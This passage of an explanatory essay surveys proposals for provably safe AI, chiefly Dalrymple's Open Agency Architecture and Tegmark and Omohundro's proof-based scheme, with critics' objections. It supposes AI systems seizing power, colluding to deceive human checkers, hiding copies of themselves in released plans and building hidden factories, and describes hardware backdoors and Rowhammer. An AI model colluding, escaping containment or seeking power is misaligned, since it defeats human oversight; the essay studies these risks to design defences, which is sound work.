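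Dalrymple's credal sets also contain every mixture of the distributions in them. This doesn't change the answer here, because any mixture of the three models gives a chance of harm between 0.1% and 2%.

Ordinary probability still applies within each model. The checker doesn't reject a plan just because something could conceivably go wrong. The plan would have passed if the chance of harm under the third model had been 0.9%. Dalrymple needed this compromise because almost any useful plan would fail if it had to be safe against every physically possible accident.

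Choosing the set is difficult. Adding a model under which every plan has a 5% chance of serious harm makes the checker reject everything, while leaving out the model with the 2% chance makes it accept the plan. A reader who summarised Dalrymple's proposal under his post said much of the work was finding a set between these extremes, and thought a small example ought to be possible. According to this reader, Dalrymple agreed and had such a demonstration on his to-do list. Kolly and Segerie also pointed out that a credal set can't protect against a possibility nobody has thought of.

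In his 2023 list, Dalrymple described a second use for credal sets: discouraging an AI from controlling people. An AI that tries to maximize its chance of success can nearly always improve that chance a little by gaining power. He therefore proposed to stop counting improvements above a reasonable level, such as 98%. A plan with a 98% chance of success would then get the highest possible score, so the AI would gain nothing by seizing a power station to reach 99.9%.

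The easiest plan to find might still involve too much power, so he added a penalty for changing the world from the way it would have gone without any powerful AI. But the penalty could encourage the AI to force events, including people's choices, to go as predicted. To prevent this, he included a very wide range of possible human behaviour in the credal set. He argued in a few sentences, without proof, that an AI would then limit the worst possible change most effectively by leaving people alone.

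### What would have to be true

Dalrymple set out the assumptions that the plan depends on. The two most important concern the world model and the specification.

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that it is feasible to train a world model that a group of people can fully understand and whose predictions are broad and accurate enough to end the period of acute risk. People could discard the parts of what an AI had learned that they couldn't understand and use the rest. Dalrymple considered the hypothesis more speculative than the separation in MuZero, whose model was not designed to be readable, but much more plausible than extracting all the knowledge in a single opaque network.

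He also thought people could check scientific principles and requirements far more easily than an AI's detailed plans. The laws of physics should remain valid even if AI changes the world dramatically, and the model wouldn't need to cover all of science. Kolly and Segerie gave the example of an AI that might interfere with experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The checker could forbid the interference without a complete theory of particle physics. They expected building the model to be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, and reported that Dalrymple believed it would cost less than CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

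The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis holds that people can find a list of features they understand that is sufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe. Each feature scores zero when nothing has gone wrong. Keeping them all near zero must make safety very likely, and it must be possible with technology that science can provide. Kolly and Segerie use Dalrymple's example of a concert, where keeping the sound below 80 decibels is enough to protect your hearing even if you don't understand music. Dalrymple hoped to find similar limits for the worst things an AI could do.

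The plan also assumes that designers can give capable systems effective time limits and that a checker can handle large policies. Dalrymple was fairly confident about the time limits but less sure about the checker, though Kolly and Segerie reported rapid progress. The best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Checkers for systems that learn to act still worked only in simple environments.

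If any assumption turned out to be false, Dalrymple expected people to find out before deployment, so that the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". A checker that proves too little would fail in this way. Suppose the chance of harm is really 0.3% and the limit is 1%. If the checker can prove only that the chance is below 4%, nobody gets to use the policy, even though it meets the limit. But a proof could still be valid if the world model lacked an important fact or the specification omitted a kind of harm. The searches for surprising events and unwelcome futures might catch such gaps, but they aren't guaranteed to.

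### Buying time

Dalrymple would have preferred AI systems that people could trust as "virtuous moral agents", but he did not expect anyone to learn how to build them before AGI was built. So he wanted a "stop-gap" that would prevent a catastrophe while people worked on the harder problem. He thought that in the long run people would still need AI that understood much more of what they value, or they would lose most of the good the future could hold.

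The specification would rule out catastrophe and perhaps require a few limited services, such as supplying clean water. Dalrymple also suggested that everyone should keep a minimum, such as enough resources to live at least as well as before. He compared such rules to laws, which in his view have greatly reduced the harm people do to one another even though they cover only part of morality. In his 2023 list, he described the aim as giving humanity some time and the freedom to experiment with less risk.

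Even with a limited specification, ending the period of acute risk might involve building infrastructure on a planetary scale, and Dalrymple accepted that this would take dangerous capabilities. He wanted to keep the most powerful AI inside a secure computer system and release only plans that had passed the check. The plans would have to be simple, so that the AI couldn't hide a copy of itself in one, and the data centre would erase its contents if anyone broke in. He also wanted nearly worldwide limits on computing power, to stop other people from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first.

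The sources disagree about how long the stopgap would have to last. In 2022 Dalrymple suggested a limit of some decades for the main policy. Kolly and Segerie described him as optimistic about finding a specification that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. They thought that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. A list of prohibitions that prevents sudden disasters might miss a harm that builds up slowly.

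Their explanation includes a schedule. Small research projects would come first, in 2023, including a version of the video game *Super Mario* built with credal sets and then a model of an electricity grid. AI companies would agree to invest more in the plan in late 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest. An international consortium would start building the full system by 2029.

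## Objections to the Open Agency Architecture and the replies

Critics had first raised some of the main objections to Dalrymple's plan in response to Drexler's AI services. Dalrymple expected to hear them again. When he posted the plan in December 2022, he added questions he expected from readers to the comment section, including how he would respond to Nate Soares of MIRI. Most of the debate took place there and, from April 2023, under Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the plan.

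### How readers received AI services

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, talked with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought the ideas were important but doubted many of the conclusions. When he wrote it, he had not read Rohin Shah's separate summary of Drexler's report.

Ngo later explained his main disagreement with Drexler in a reply to Scott Alexander, quoted in *Eric Drexler*, an entry on a wiki about Alexander's blog. Drexler expected AI to consist of separate modules and claimed that such systems would not be dangerous agents, while Ngo expected unified AGIs that nobody could divide this way.

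By 2023 companies were building foundation models, large networks trained once on a broad range of data and then adapted to many tasks. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of Drexler's 2019 report but thought it had neglected these models. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. A wiki entry quotes another reader who thought that AI was moving towards one huge system, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing would have led anyone to expect. But the entry also quotes a later verdict that the report is among the works of AI futurism that have "aged the best".

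Readers could disagree this much because Drexler had written about both how developers would build AI and how people would use it. Foundation models mainly affect how developers build it, since, as Drexler argued, language models can readily play the different roles his design needs. But they create a new difficulty, because the system that proposes a plan and the system that criticises it may have the same blind spots if they are copies of the same network.

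### Does one service contain the whole problem?

In a review of research proposals for aligning AGI, Soares wrote that most of them neglected what he called the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities start to work in many new areas but its alignment does not carry over as well. He objected that if an AI were split into services, either the services would fail to capture what makes intelligence powerful and so be irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem with it.

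Suppose people want a kind of factory that no engineer has thought of. A planner that only rearranges familiar designs won't find it, and one inventive enough to find it might also be inventive enough to get around the people and machines that check its work.

Drexler replied that the objection confused his AI services model with a separate argument, that people can readily prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. He argued that collusion is fragile under conditions that developers could quite naturally create, and he did not assume that intelligence must be limited. He attributed the objection to "GTP-Nate", so he may have thought it was a chatbot's. Dalrymple had posted Soares's real words, but he had also given GPT-3.5 some of Soares's criticism and asked it to imitate Soares, and it had called the plan "a really interesting proposal".

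Drexler answers the complaint that his services would be too weak to matter, but his system still contains a very capable planner and relies on its other parts to catch the planner if it misbehaves.

Dalrymple accepted that one part of his system would contain "enough AGI" and placed it in the planning step, where an AI looks for a policy. He relied on the formal specification and the model checker to direct it. He also relied on the checker to address inner misalignment, in which training produces a network with goals its designers did not intend. He argued that the checker could rule out behaviour that violated the specification, whatever its cause. The checker examines the entire network, including the parts that people can't interpret.

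One reader described the plan as an elaborate way of boxing an AI that might be completely misaligned. This design is a substantial answer to Soares because it doesn't require the planner to stay aligned when its abilities jump. The plan's safety then depends on whether the model and the specification are good enough to expose a harmful policy.

Soares had also complained that dividing AI into services was a way to avoid the central problem. Dalrymple did not object to this description if "the central problem" meant building a system that humanity would be happy to defer to forever. He had offered the plan only as a stopgap.

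A commenter who said they had at most skimmed the post thought Dalrymple had defined the central problem too ambitiously. The commenter saw the problem as building a system that gains new understanding, in whatever fields an impressive task requires, without killing people. Dalrymple can't leave that problem for later, because his plan calls for impressive tasks.

### Where the ingenuity comes from

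The same commenter warned that the plan risked playing "shell games" with the source of its large effects on the world, though no more than similar proposals did. The phrase refers to the trick in which the ball always turns out to be under a different shell. *Shell games* (tsvibt, 2022) had made the general argument about a month before Dalrymple's post.

The essay compares some alignment proposals to designs for perpetual motion machines. When someone asks the inventor what lifts the weights on one side of a wheel, he says the weights on the other side do. When she asks why those pull harder, he mentions a sliding bar, and when she asks what moves the bar, he adds a ramp. Each answer sounds plausible, but the machine still has no source of energy.

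According to tsvibt, an alignment proposal can hide intelligence in the same way. Its inventor calls each part too weak to be dangerous but expects the whole to transform the world. Some part or combination of parts must then work out how to do this, and people need to understand that process to know what the system is aimed at. tsvibt suggested asking where a system gains new understanding, what determines the direction of its effects, and how much it depends on human judgement.

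Dalrymple replied that he expected the first step, building the world model, mostly to consolidate science that people already understand. AI might also have to repair some holes in the model, where a clever planner could deduce that the real world must work differently and exploit the difference. He thought there would be few of these, because even an extremely capable reasoner could not settle most open questions in physics from existing data. He expected the second step to require ingenuity, but in engineering, and the checker would examine the result.

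Dalrymple can say where the ingenuity enters, unlike the inventor of a perpetual motion wheel, who can't say where the energy enters. But science and engineering may not separate so neatly. Choosing a molecule for a new drug may count as engineering, but finding out what it does in the body is often new science. If the world model lacks that knowledge, a sound checker must reject the drug or leave it undecided until somebody extends the model. AI systems would then be making discoveries in the first step after all, and people would have to judge whether those discoveries were true.

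### Soares's request for a small example

Soares also wrote the summary, posted under Dalrymple's post, that called for a small example of credal sets at work. He described the aim as a logical statement whose proof would solve a standard test problem in AI alignment. In that problem, an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level on a plate, and must have no other large effect on the world. The task requires very advanced technology but little moral judgement.

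The theorem to prove is that a policy will, with fairly high probability under every model in the credal set, produce the strawberries and do nothing else of importance. For every harmful policy that an AI might try to slip past people, the set must therefore contain a model that reveals the harm. Soares objected that finding a policy that passes may be essentially the same task as building and aligning an AGI. He also objected that any system capable of finding one will put the theorem under adversarial pressure, since it may find exactly the policies that satisfy the theorem but are still harmful.

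Suppose one policy in a million causes harm that no model in the set reveals. People who test 100 random policies have about a 0.01% chance of encountering one, while an AI that searches ten million will encounter about ten. If causing hidden harm makes the task easier, those ten may look like the best policies available.

Soares wanted to see a toy problem in which only mild policies passed. He imagined a mild policy as one that would neither keep pushing for better results nor stop at the first acceptable one. Failure would be strong evidence against a method, because one that can't separate good policies from bad ones in a tiny world is unlikely to do so in the real one. Success would be weaker evidence in its favor, since designers can list all the ways to cheat in a tiny world.

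He was not persuaded by the rest of the plan, though he admitted he hadn't looked at it closely. But he gave Dalrymple credit for relying on narrow, testable machinery that plausibly works, and thought it might be useful even if it couldn't withstand a superintelligent adversary. Kolly and Segerie quote his overall opinion that Dalrymple's technical hopes were doubtful, but that Dalrymple was "in the rare position" of having a plan that might be feasible if they came true.

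### Could people write the specification, or read it?

Another commenter asked why people should write a formal specification when they could judge the plans directly. The commenter argued that people don't have such a specification in their heads and would have to use the same informal judgement to decide whether one led to good results. The commenter added that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long, and that a specification of what they want would probably be much longer.

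Dalrymple answered that informal judgement is inconsistent, because people disagree with one another and with themselves, and judge equivalent situations differently. He thought they would be even worse at judging plans than outcomes. Since he wanted to specify only a few important limits, he hoped the right concepts would make the specification surprisingly short.

Dalrymple also differed from Russell on this point. He preferred to have people discuss their wishes with AI systems and record the results in a form they could inspect, rather than have a machine infer those wishes from their behaviour.

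He cited Google's code as evidence that people can review a long formal text. It has several billion lines, and he said at least three people had reviewed each one. If a specification contains 100 errors and each of three reviewers independently misses 20% of them, fewer than one error will remain on average. But reviewers who share a misunderstanding may miss the same errors, and if all three overlook the same 20%, 20 errors remain. Google can also correct its code after something goes wrong, whereas there might be no second chance to correct a specification meant to prevent catastrophe.

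Dalrymple hoped that AI assistants would help people understand the specification, but warned that the assistants' explanations could not replace understanding, because language models often say untrue things. He has since made this part of his work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has described interfaces through which AI assistants would help people write and review world models and specifications, and sample the futures that a policy might produce. Sampling futures partly answers the commenter, since it lets people test the formal specification against their informal judgement.

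People who understand a specification may still disagree with it. Kolly and Segerie asked who would take part in the bargaining Dalrymple proposed. The parties might be countries, religions, companies or generations, including people not yet born. Somebody would have to choose their representatives, decide how much weight each party deserved and estimate what each would gain or lose. A program can calculate a fair compromise only after people have settled these questions. Kolly and Segerie hoped that most parties would put human survival first, but they weren't sure the process would be robust.

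### Would the AI systems collude?

Having AI systems check one another fails if they cooperate to deceive people. Drexler argued that large human conspiracies are difficult because somebody may defect, and that designers can make AI conspiracies even harder by making the systems different from one another.

Suppose each system independently has a 20% chance of exposing a conspiracy. The chance that none exposes it is 64% with two systems and about 11% with ten. If the ten are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 80%. Adding systems helps only if they are different enough to disagree, which is harder to arrange when one foundation model can fill every role.

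Dalrymple found Drexler's argument convincing for large groups of carefully designed systems, but not for two AI systems free to interact as they liked. He agreed with Yudkowsky that collusion between two such systems would become almost certain as they approached superintelligence. This concern applied to safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

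In the Open Agency Architecture, the AI systems that guide the model checker can't make it accept a false proof, so they have little opportunity to coordinate or gain power. But other AI systems help write the world model and the specification, and a mistake in either affects what the proof means. If the system that writes part of the model and the system that checks it for errors both miss the same danger, only human reviewers can catch the omission.

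### Time and cost

Several readers thought the plan was too big. One called it "far too ambitious" and proposed starting with simulated worlds much simpler than the real one, where people could test new forms of government such as futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. This reader pointed out that nobody had ever steered any world. Dalrymple agreed that the work should begin with far simpler worlds. He suggested that forecasters build highly simplified models of the outcomes of different actions, while a wider group of people decided how much they valued each outcome.

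Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong contributor with a rival proposal called *LOVE in a simbox*, was more worried about time. He would test AI agents in simulations built with video-game technology, to see whether they cared about the other inhabitants. These simulations would be faster and cheaper than Dalrymple's formally verified models. The agents probably couldn't formally prove what their actions would do, but Cannell thought his method would impose a lower safety tax (the performance, money or time given up for safety). He wrote in December 2022 that he would be surprised if AI did not surpass humans within five years, and he feared there might not be enough time even for his own plan.

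Kolly and Segerie expected Dalrymple's safety tax to be high, because the leading companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. They thought this delay would also encourage people to put the plan off until AGI was very close. If AGI arrived early, or if one major company refused to join, the plan could quickly fail.

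They also thought that an AI able to formalise as much science as the plan requires would be more capable than one able to publish papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By the time such a system existed, AI might already be able to improve itself, so the world would need strong coordination before the project could finish. They considered OpenAI's intention to have AI systems help with alignment research more realistic, because such systems seemed much easier to build than the world model.

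Other readers questioned the estimate that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One, who had years of experience simulating quantum chemistry, objected to the assumption that people "only" need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels. Simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take hundreds of processor cores several days, and a cube one millimetre across contains 10^18 of those. Dalrymple's model would use coarser descriptions wherever it could, but someone has to know when they are safe. The reader worried that a superintelligent AI might invent something that depends on an effect the usual approximations miss.

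One reader raised a similar problem from computer security, asking how a formal model could guarantee something as simple as an accurate list of the programs running on a computer. An AI might interfere with the list through a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The reader asked whether the model would have to include every such flaw, or whether people would have to formally verify all the hardware and software. Someone replied that the checker could reject any action unless the model showed that the action was very unlikely to exploit a flaw. The reader agreed that this would be easier, but would still be surprised if anyone soon achieved even this guarantee for an AI that did useful work. A checker this cautious might reject most of the AI's useful actions.

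Readers differed widely on what was feasible. One thought the simulation would take about 60 years to build, not six. Another thought Dalrymple wanted more than 95% confidence in success, and that testing an AI in many simulated worlds could give 80% confidence with a less precise model. That would be a different kind of project, since it would replace proof with experiment.

### Why some people supported the plan anyway

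Kolly and Segerie called the plan "crazy" but recommended exploring it because the problem was extremely hard. They noted that some Airbus models have never had a severe accident and that people have built the International Space Station. These examples are encouraging evidence of what large organisations can do, though aircraft designers had decades of earlier crashes to learn from. Kolly and Segerie also expected AI systems just short of AGI to do much of the work.

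They also thought governments and companies might find it easier to join a project with a positive goal than to accept a slowdown. Dalrymple argued that decision-makers would be more willing to cooperate if they knew how the resulting AI would be governed and expected to benefit from it. The plan covers both accidents and deliberate misuse, which could broaden its support.

A commenter who had spent more than 20 hours with Dalrymple was impressed by how many technical questions he had already answered for himself. The commenter promised time and resources, hoping there was a 10–20% chance that the plan would become a credible alternative to ever larger language models within a couple of years. *Gaia Network*, a proposal posted in December 2023, endorsed Dalrymple's use of negotiation and explicit models but recommended reaching his goals in smaller, practical steps. In February 2024, simeon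 c wrote in *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* that he considered Dalrymple's plan the most credible alternative to scaling up current models, partly because he thought ambitious attempts to interpret those models were very unlikely to work.

Much of this support depended on a low opinion of the alternatives. Someone could agree with most of the technical objections and still want to fund the research if every other plan looked worse.

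### The missing demonstration

Kolly and Segerie's published schedule called for a toy version of *Super Mario* in the second half of 2023. In May of that year, a LessWrong post set out a roadmap for a collaborative prototype. About two years after Dalrymple first described the plan, one of the two authors reviewed their explanation and complained that the toy version still hadn't appeared. People at the non-profit AI Objectives Institute had apparently tried something, but he knew of no public result.

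He thought that if the game was easy to build, somebody should have built it by then, and if it was hard, people needed to know. He did not recommend more designs of this kind to policymakers, mainly because of the lack of prototypes. He praised Dalrymple's success in bringing people together, but thought the technical work was behind schedule and the plan would probably not be ready in time.

The idea of an infra-Bayesian *Super Mario* was unclear. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions that Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop. A reader who had studied the theory under her for six months had no idea what such a game could mean, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either.

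Another reviewer wanted examples closer to the plan's intended use. The reviewer asked how anyone would prove that a robot factory designed by a superintelligent AI was safe, and whether an AI could do household chores or write software for people to run. The reviewer thought a provably safe robot factory was implausible, but also about the least that AI would have to provide to be useful. Dalrymple's supporters had mostly funded work on the underlying mathematics. The reviewer would have started with small prototypes to test the most doubtful assumptions, expecting the prototypes to fail and preferring to find out early.

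Dalrymple marked his original post as largely outdated in March 2024 and referred readers to Safeguarded AI, the programme he was then running at ARIA. A simple demonstration of the Safeguarded AI process existed by the time of a later ARIA funding call, which asked for small, self-contained prototypes that resembled it but used progressively harder environments, such as Atari games. The second version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* also describes planned demonstrations in areas such as software verification, hardware security and the control of physical machinery.

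Testing the plan on a game would show that its parts can work together, but it might not be the example Soares wanted. The programmers of an Atari game wrote all its rules, so a model of the game can copy them, and there is little need for rival models. A harder test would hide some of the rules from the people building the model, then reward an AI for finding policies that pass the check but break the specification in the real game.

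## Whether a proof about a model says anything about the world

A safety theorem is true of a model, but the model may describe the world wrongly, so a system proved safe could still cause harm. Hiding some of a game's rules from the people who model it would imitate this problem, which nobody can avoid outside games.

Russell and his colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a verified machine can still do harm if the theorem's assumptions about its environment are false. Those assumptions can't be verified by logic, so somebody has to check them by observing and measuring the environment. The objection applies to both families of proposals, because Russell's off-switch theorem depends on a model of how people make decisions and Dalrymple's check depends on a model of how the physical world works.

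Suppose a checker proves that the chance of serious harm is at most p if the model is right, and there is a probability q that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of harm may then be as high as

(1 − q)p + q

If p is 0.1% and q is 5%, this comes to about 5.1%. A perfect proof (p = 0) would lower it only to 5%, while halving q would lower it to about 2.6%. The formula can overstate the risk, because a machine with a wrong model may still do no harm. But an AI searching for the best plan, or an attacker searching for a weakness, may find the places where the model is wrong.

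Dalrymple, writing as davidad in a comment under his 2022 post, recalled once arguing against Russell that no formal model can prove anything about real-world effects, because "the map is not the territory". He now agreed with Russell that people could plausibly get good enough maps. He thought this would probably take credal sets, to represent uncertainty that a single probability can't express, whereas Russell mostly used ordinary probability. He also thought humanity could get through its present stage without teaching machines very much of what it values.

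Both points would lower q, because a theorem that holds for a whole set of models is still useful if any one of them is right, and a system that needs to represent less can be wrong in fewer ways. But they work better as descriptions of a good enough model of the world than as reasons to expect one in time.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof

In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro made the strongest claim for proof, promising guarantees that would hold even against an adversary far more intelligent than people. They wanted proofs about software, hardware and social institutions. Code would carry its own proof, and secure hardware would check each sensitive action against a set of rules, which they called a provable contract. Further contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by fixing a voting procedure.

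Tegmark and Omohundro illustrated their scheme for provably safe systems with a terrorist group that plans to use an AGI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to release it. Under the scheme, every stage of the attack would fail. The design program would produce only molecules that were provably safe for humans, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof before operating.

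A small program would check all these proofs. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can require an enormous search, but checking one only means following its steps. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed to a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a formal library of mathematics. Under their plan, an AI could write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

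They also expected the search for proofs to become much easier. If a proof involves 40 yes-or-no choices, there are 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about a trillion. If a language model can split the problem into two parts with 20 choices each, there are only 2 × 2²⁰, or about two million. They cited one program that proved 56.5% of MetaMath's theorems in 2020 and another that proved 82.6% in 2022.

### The "only path" argument

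Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that only proof can guarantee safety begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since even the largest computer has a finite number of states, they concluded that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI might find it, and a malicious one would use it.

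Judging whether a system is safe by whether its safety can be proved works for a program that the axioms describe completely, but it is less reliable for a physical system. Suppose the axioms describe a door that opens with a key, but leave open whether anyone can pick the lock. Nobody can then prove that the room is safe from burglars, even if the real lock is impossible to pick. Adding an axiom that nobody can pick it makes the proof easy, even if a burglar could pick the real lock. A proof may therefore fail or succeed only because the axioms leave out too much or assume too much.

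Tegmark and Omohundro also argued that an adversary can manipulate any evidence other than proof. An AI model that behaves well in tests may still misbehave when somebody attacks it with the right prompt. Careful companies can't prevent this on their own, because other people can run and alter openly available models. Tegmark and Omohundro thought proof was worth the expense, and asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion in a world that produces about $105 trillion a year. Their point about manipulation is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but an adversary who can manipulate test results may also be able to manipulate the measurements that go into the model a proof is about.

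The paper acknowledges that hardware is a weak point. Its open problems include limiting the errors people make when they treat a physical device as a computation, and proving that a device will detect every physically possible kind of tampering. People would also need trustworthy sensors, since somebody could hack a single camera and alter its video.

Tegmark and Omohundro's paper describes an attack in which somebody hides an extra capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, in a computer chip. Each time a rare instruction runs, the capacitor charges a little, and eventually this opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's intended logical design would remain valid, because that design doesn't include the capacitor. The paper leaves open problems like this one, where the physical system differs from the model, for later research.

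### First reactions

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the proposal as a possible way to develop AGI safely. In October 2023, a blogger reviewed the paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. The blogger had previously heard only vague claims about what theorem provers could do for AI, but the paper convinced the blogger that the strategy was plausible.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, was less convinced. He had no idea how anyone would formally specify "don't drive humanity extinct", a requirement that the paper mentions before turning to easier ones. The easier ones confused him too. Tegmark and Omohundro thought it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Mowshowitz asked how anyone could prove this, since it seemed to depend on physical facts about the computer that a bug or physical manipulation could upset. The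 two views are compatible, because writing down a requirement differs from showing that a real computer meets it.

In an online discussion of his paper with Tegmark, Omohundro said he was looking for "an absolute foundation of trust". He thought people had only two absolute guarantees, mathematical proof and the laws of physics. But a guarantee about a particular device also depends on people's knowledge of how it works, which is not absolute.

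In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said proofs about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what all of the DNA in the human body does. He broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but did not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thought that anyone who built verified tools instead of generally capable AI couldn't compete.

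### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024) made the most thorough case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth so much money that several would already exist if such proofs were remotely practical. Omohundro replied at length and accepted that the slow adoption of formal methods was some evidence that they were difficult, but he thought the need for them and the tools for using them were both changing quickly.

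Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to explore every state that part of the landing system's design could reach, including states that their simulations would have missed. This guaranteed that the design had no errors for any permitted input. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or a short circuit or defective transistor in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

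Another reader offered ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, as a more encouraging example. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and his colleagues published a formal verification of it in 2015. Their guarantee comes closer to the physical world because it concerns how aircraft move. But it covers a simplified model in which the aircraft respond correctly to the system's decisions and have no mechanical faults. The researchers used simulations to examine many of the problems the formal analysis uncovered.

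Dickson argued more generally that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about engineered systems in the physical world. Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary life, and that it fails only in extreme conditions such as those near black holes. He added that engineers use simpler models and know when those models apply, and that there are about five million bridges, yet collapses are rare enough to make the news.

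A critic answered that the rules for building bridges work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and look for places where the rules were too vague. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and took this as a reason to make the models stricter.

He also gave one of the clearest examples of the difficulty. In the usual model of computer memory, reading one cell doesn't affect its neighbours. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain cells until nearby bits flip, and attackers can use this to steal cryptographic keys. Somebody could correctly prove from the usual model that the keys are secure, and still have them stolen. Omohundro proposed a more detailed model of the chip's electrical behaviour, together with AI that rewrites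 programs so that they never read memory in a dangerous pattern. This might well stop Rowhammer, but engineers could design such a defence only after somebody had discovered the effect.

Dickson also argued that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He thought that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

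Defenders considered this unfair because they wanted to prove something narrower. Omohundro suggested that a government body could sign the sequences it considered safe, and that DNA synthesis machines could refuse to make anything else. The proof would cover only whether a machine refused unsigned sequences, and experts would still judge which sequences were safe. This plan is much more plausible, but it is a retreat from the 2023 paper, which required the design program to prove that a molecule was safe for humans.

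Even a perfect model needs data about initial conditions. Dickson pointed out that researchers at Google took years to map a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map takes up 1.4 petabytes, and people still have to correct its errors by hand.

Omohundro replied to a similar worry that simulation isn't the only way to prove something. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation m d²x/dt² = −kx. Here m is the weight's mass, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. If v is its speed, the total energy

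E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since the first term can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. Nobody needs to know where it started or how fast it was going, only an upper limit on its energy.

The reply rebuts the claim that every guarantee needs complete data. But the limit holds only while nobody pushes the weight. A reader also doubted that a complex AI built from neural networks would have such a neat regularity. Omohundro agreed that nobody could predict such a system in detail and suggested proving only that it stays within certain constraints.

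Dickson did not expect AI to solve these problems in time. He thought an AGI would be roughly as good as a human expert, and human experts had already put millions of hours into physics and biology without producing the necessary models. If the models required a superintelligent AI, the danger would already exist by the time they were available. Tegmark and Omohundro had raised a related worry that an AI might need to be at least at AGI level before it could turn all of its own knowledge into code.

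Dickson's last objection was that people would have to keep inspecting the machines. To rely on a proof about a DNA synthesiser, someone has to check that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring, and a person using a chatbot over the internet has no way to do this. Dickson thought companies would be unlikely to allow such inspections, which could also reveal weaknesses to attackers. Omohundro wanted devices that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, along with verifiable records of how each part was made and maintained. This would replace many of the inspectors with sensors, so it depends on trustworthy sensors, which the 2023 paper lists as an open problem.

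Another defender complained that Dickson demanded certainty, although the 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI also accepts a limit on the probability of harm. Dickson answered that a small failure rate offers little protection against an adversary who can try again. If a machine makes a dangerous pathogen in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

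The guarantee would also cover only machines built to require proofs. One reader imagined a hostile AGI setting up its own factories underground or in space. Omohundro called the problem of a hidden AGI "potentially huge". He thought networks of sensors might help detect one, but admitted he didn't yet understand how this would work.

### What cheaper proofs leave undone

Much of this dispute concerns three separate tasks: writing a specification, getting a faithful model of the world, and finding a proof. AI has made far more visible progress in finding proofs than in the other two.

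In August 2024, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. He pointed to programs that were quickly getting better at writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Many of these programs train on a shared library that contains most of an undergraduate mathematics course.

A proof in pure mathematics needs no model of the physical world, and its specification is the statement of the theorem. A program can therefore get better at proving theorems without getting better at modeling the world or writing specifications.

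Verified software is closer to what Tegmark and Omohundro wanted. In one talk, Tegmark described what he called a toy example, a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted the network's method into Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark also promotes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI produces both the code and a proof that the code meets it.

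The person can still get the specification wrong. Suppose she asks for a program that takes a list of numbers and returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI can easily prove that it does. She forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and a better theorem prover would not correct that omission.

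Requirements about harm to other people are much harder to write. One supporter of proof-carrying code thought it realistic to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or even that it resists almost every attack. But a program might send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Nobody can list every such bug in a specification, and the same is true of the undiscovered flaws that worried a reader of Dalrymple's plan.

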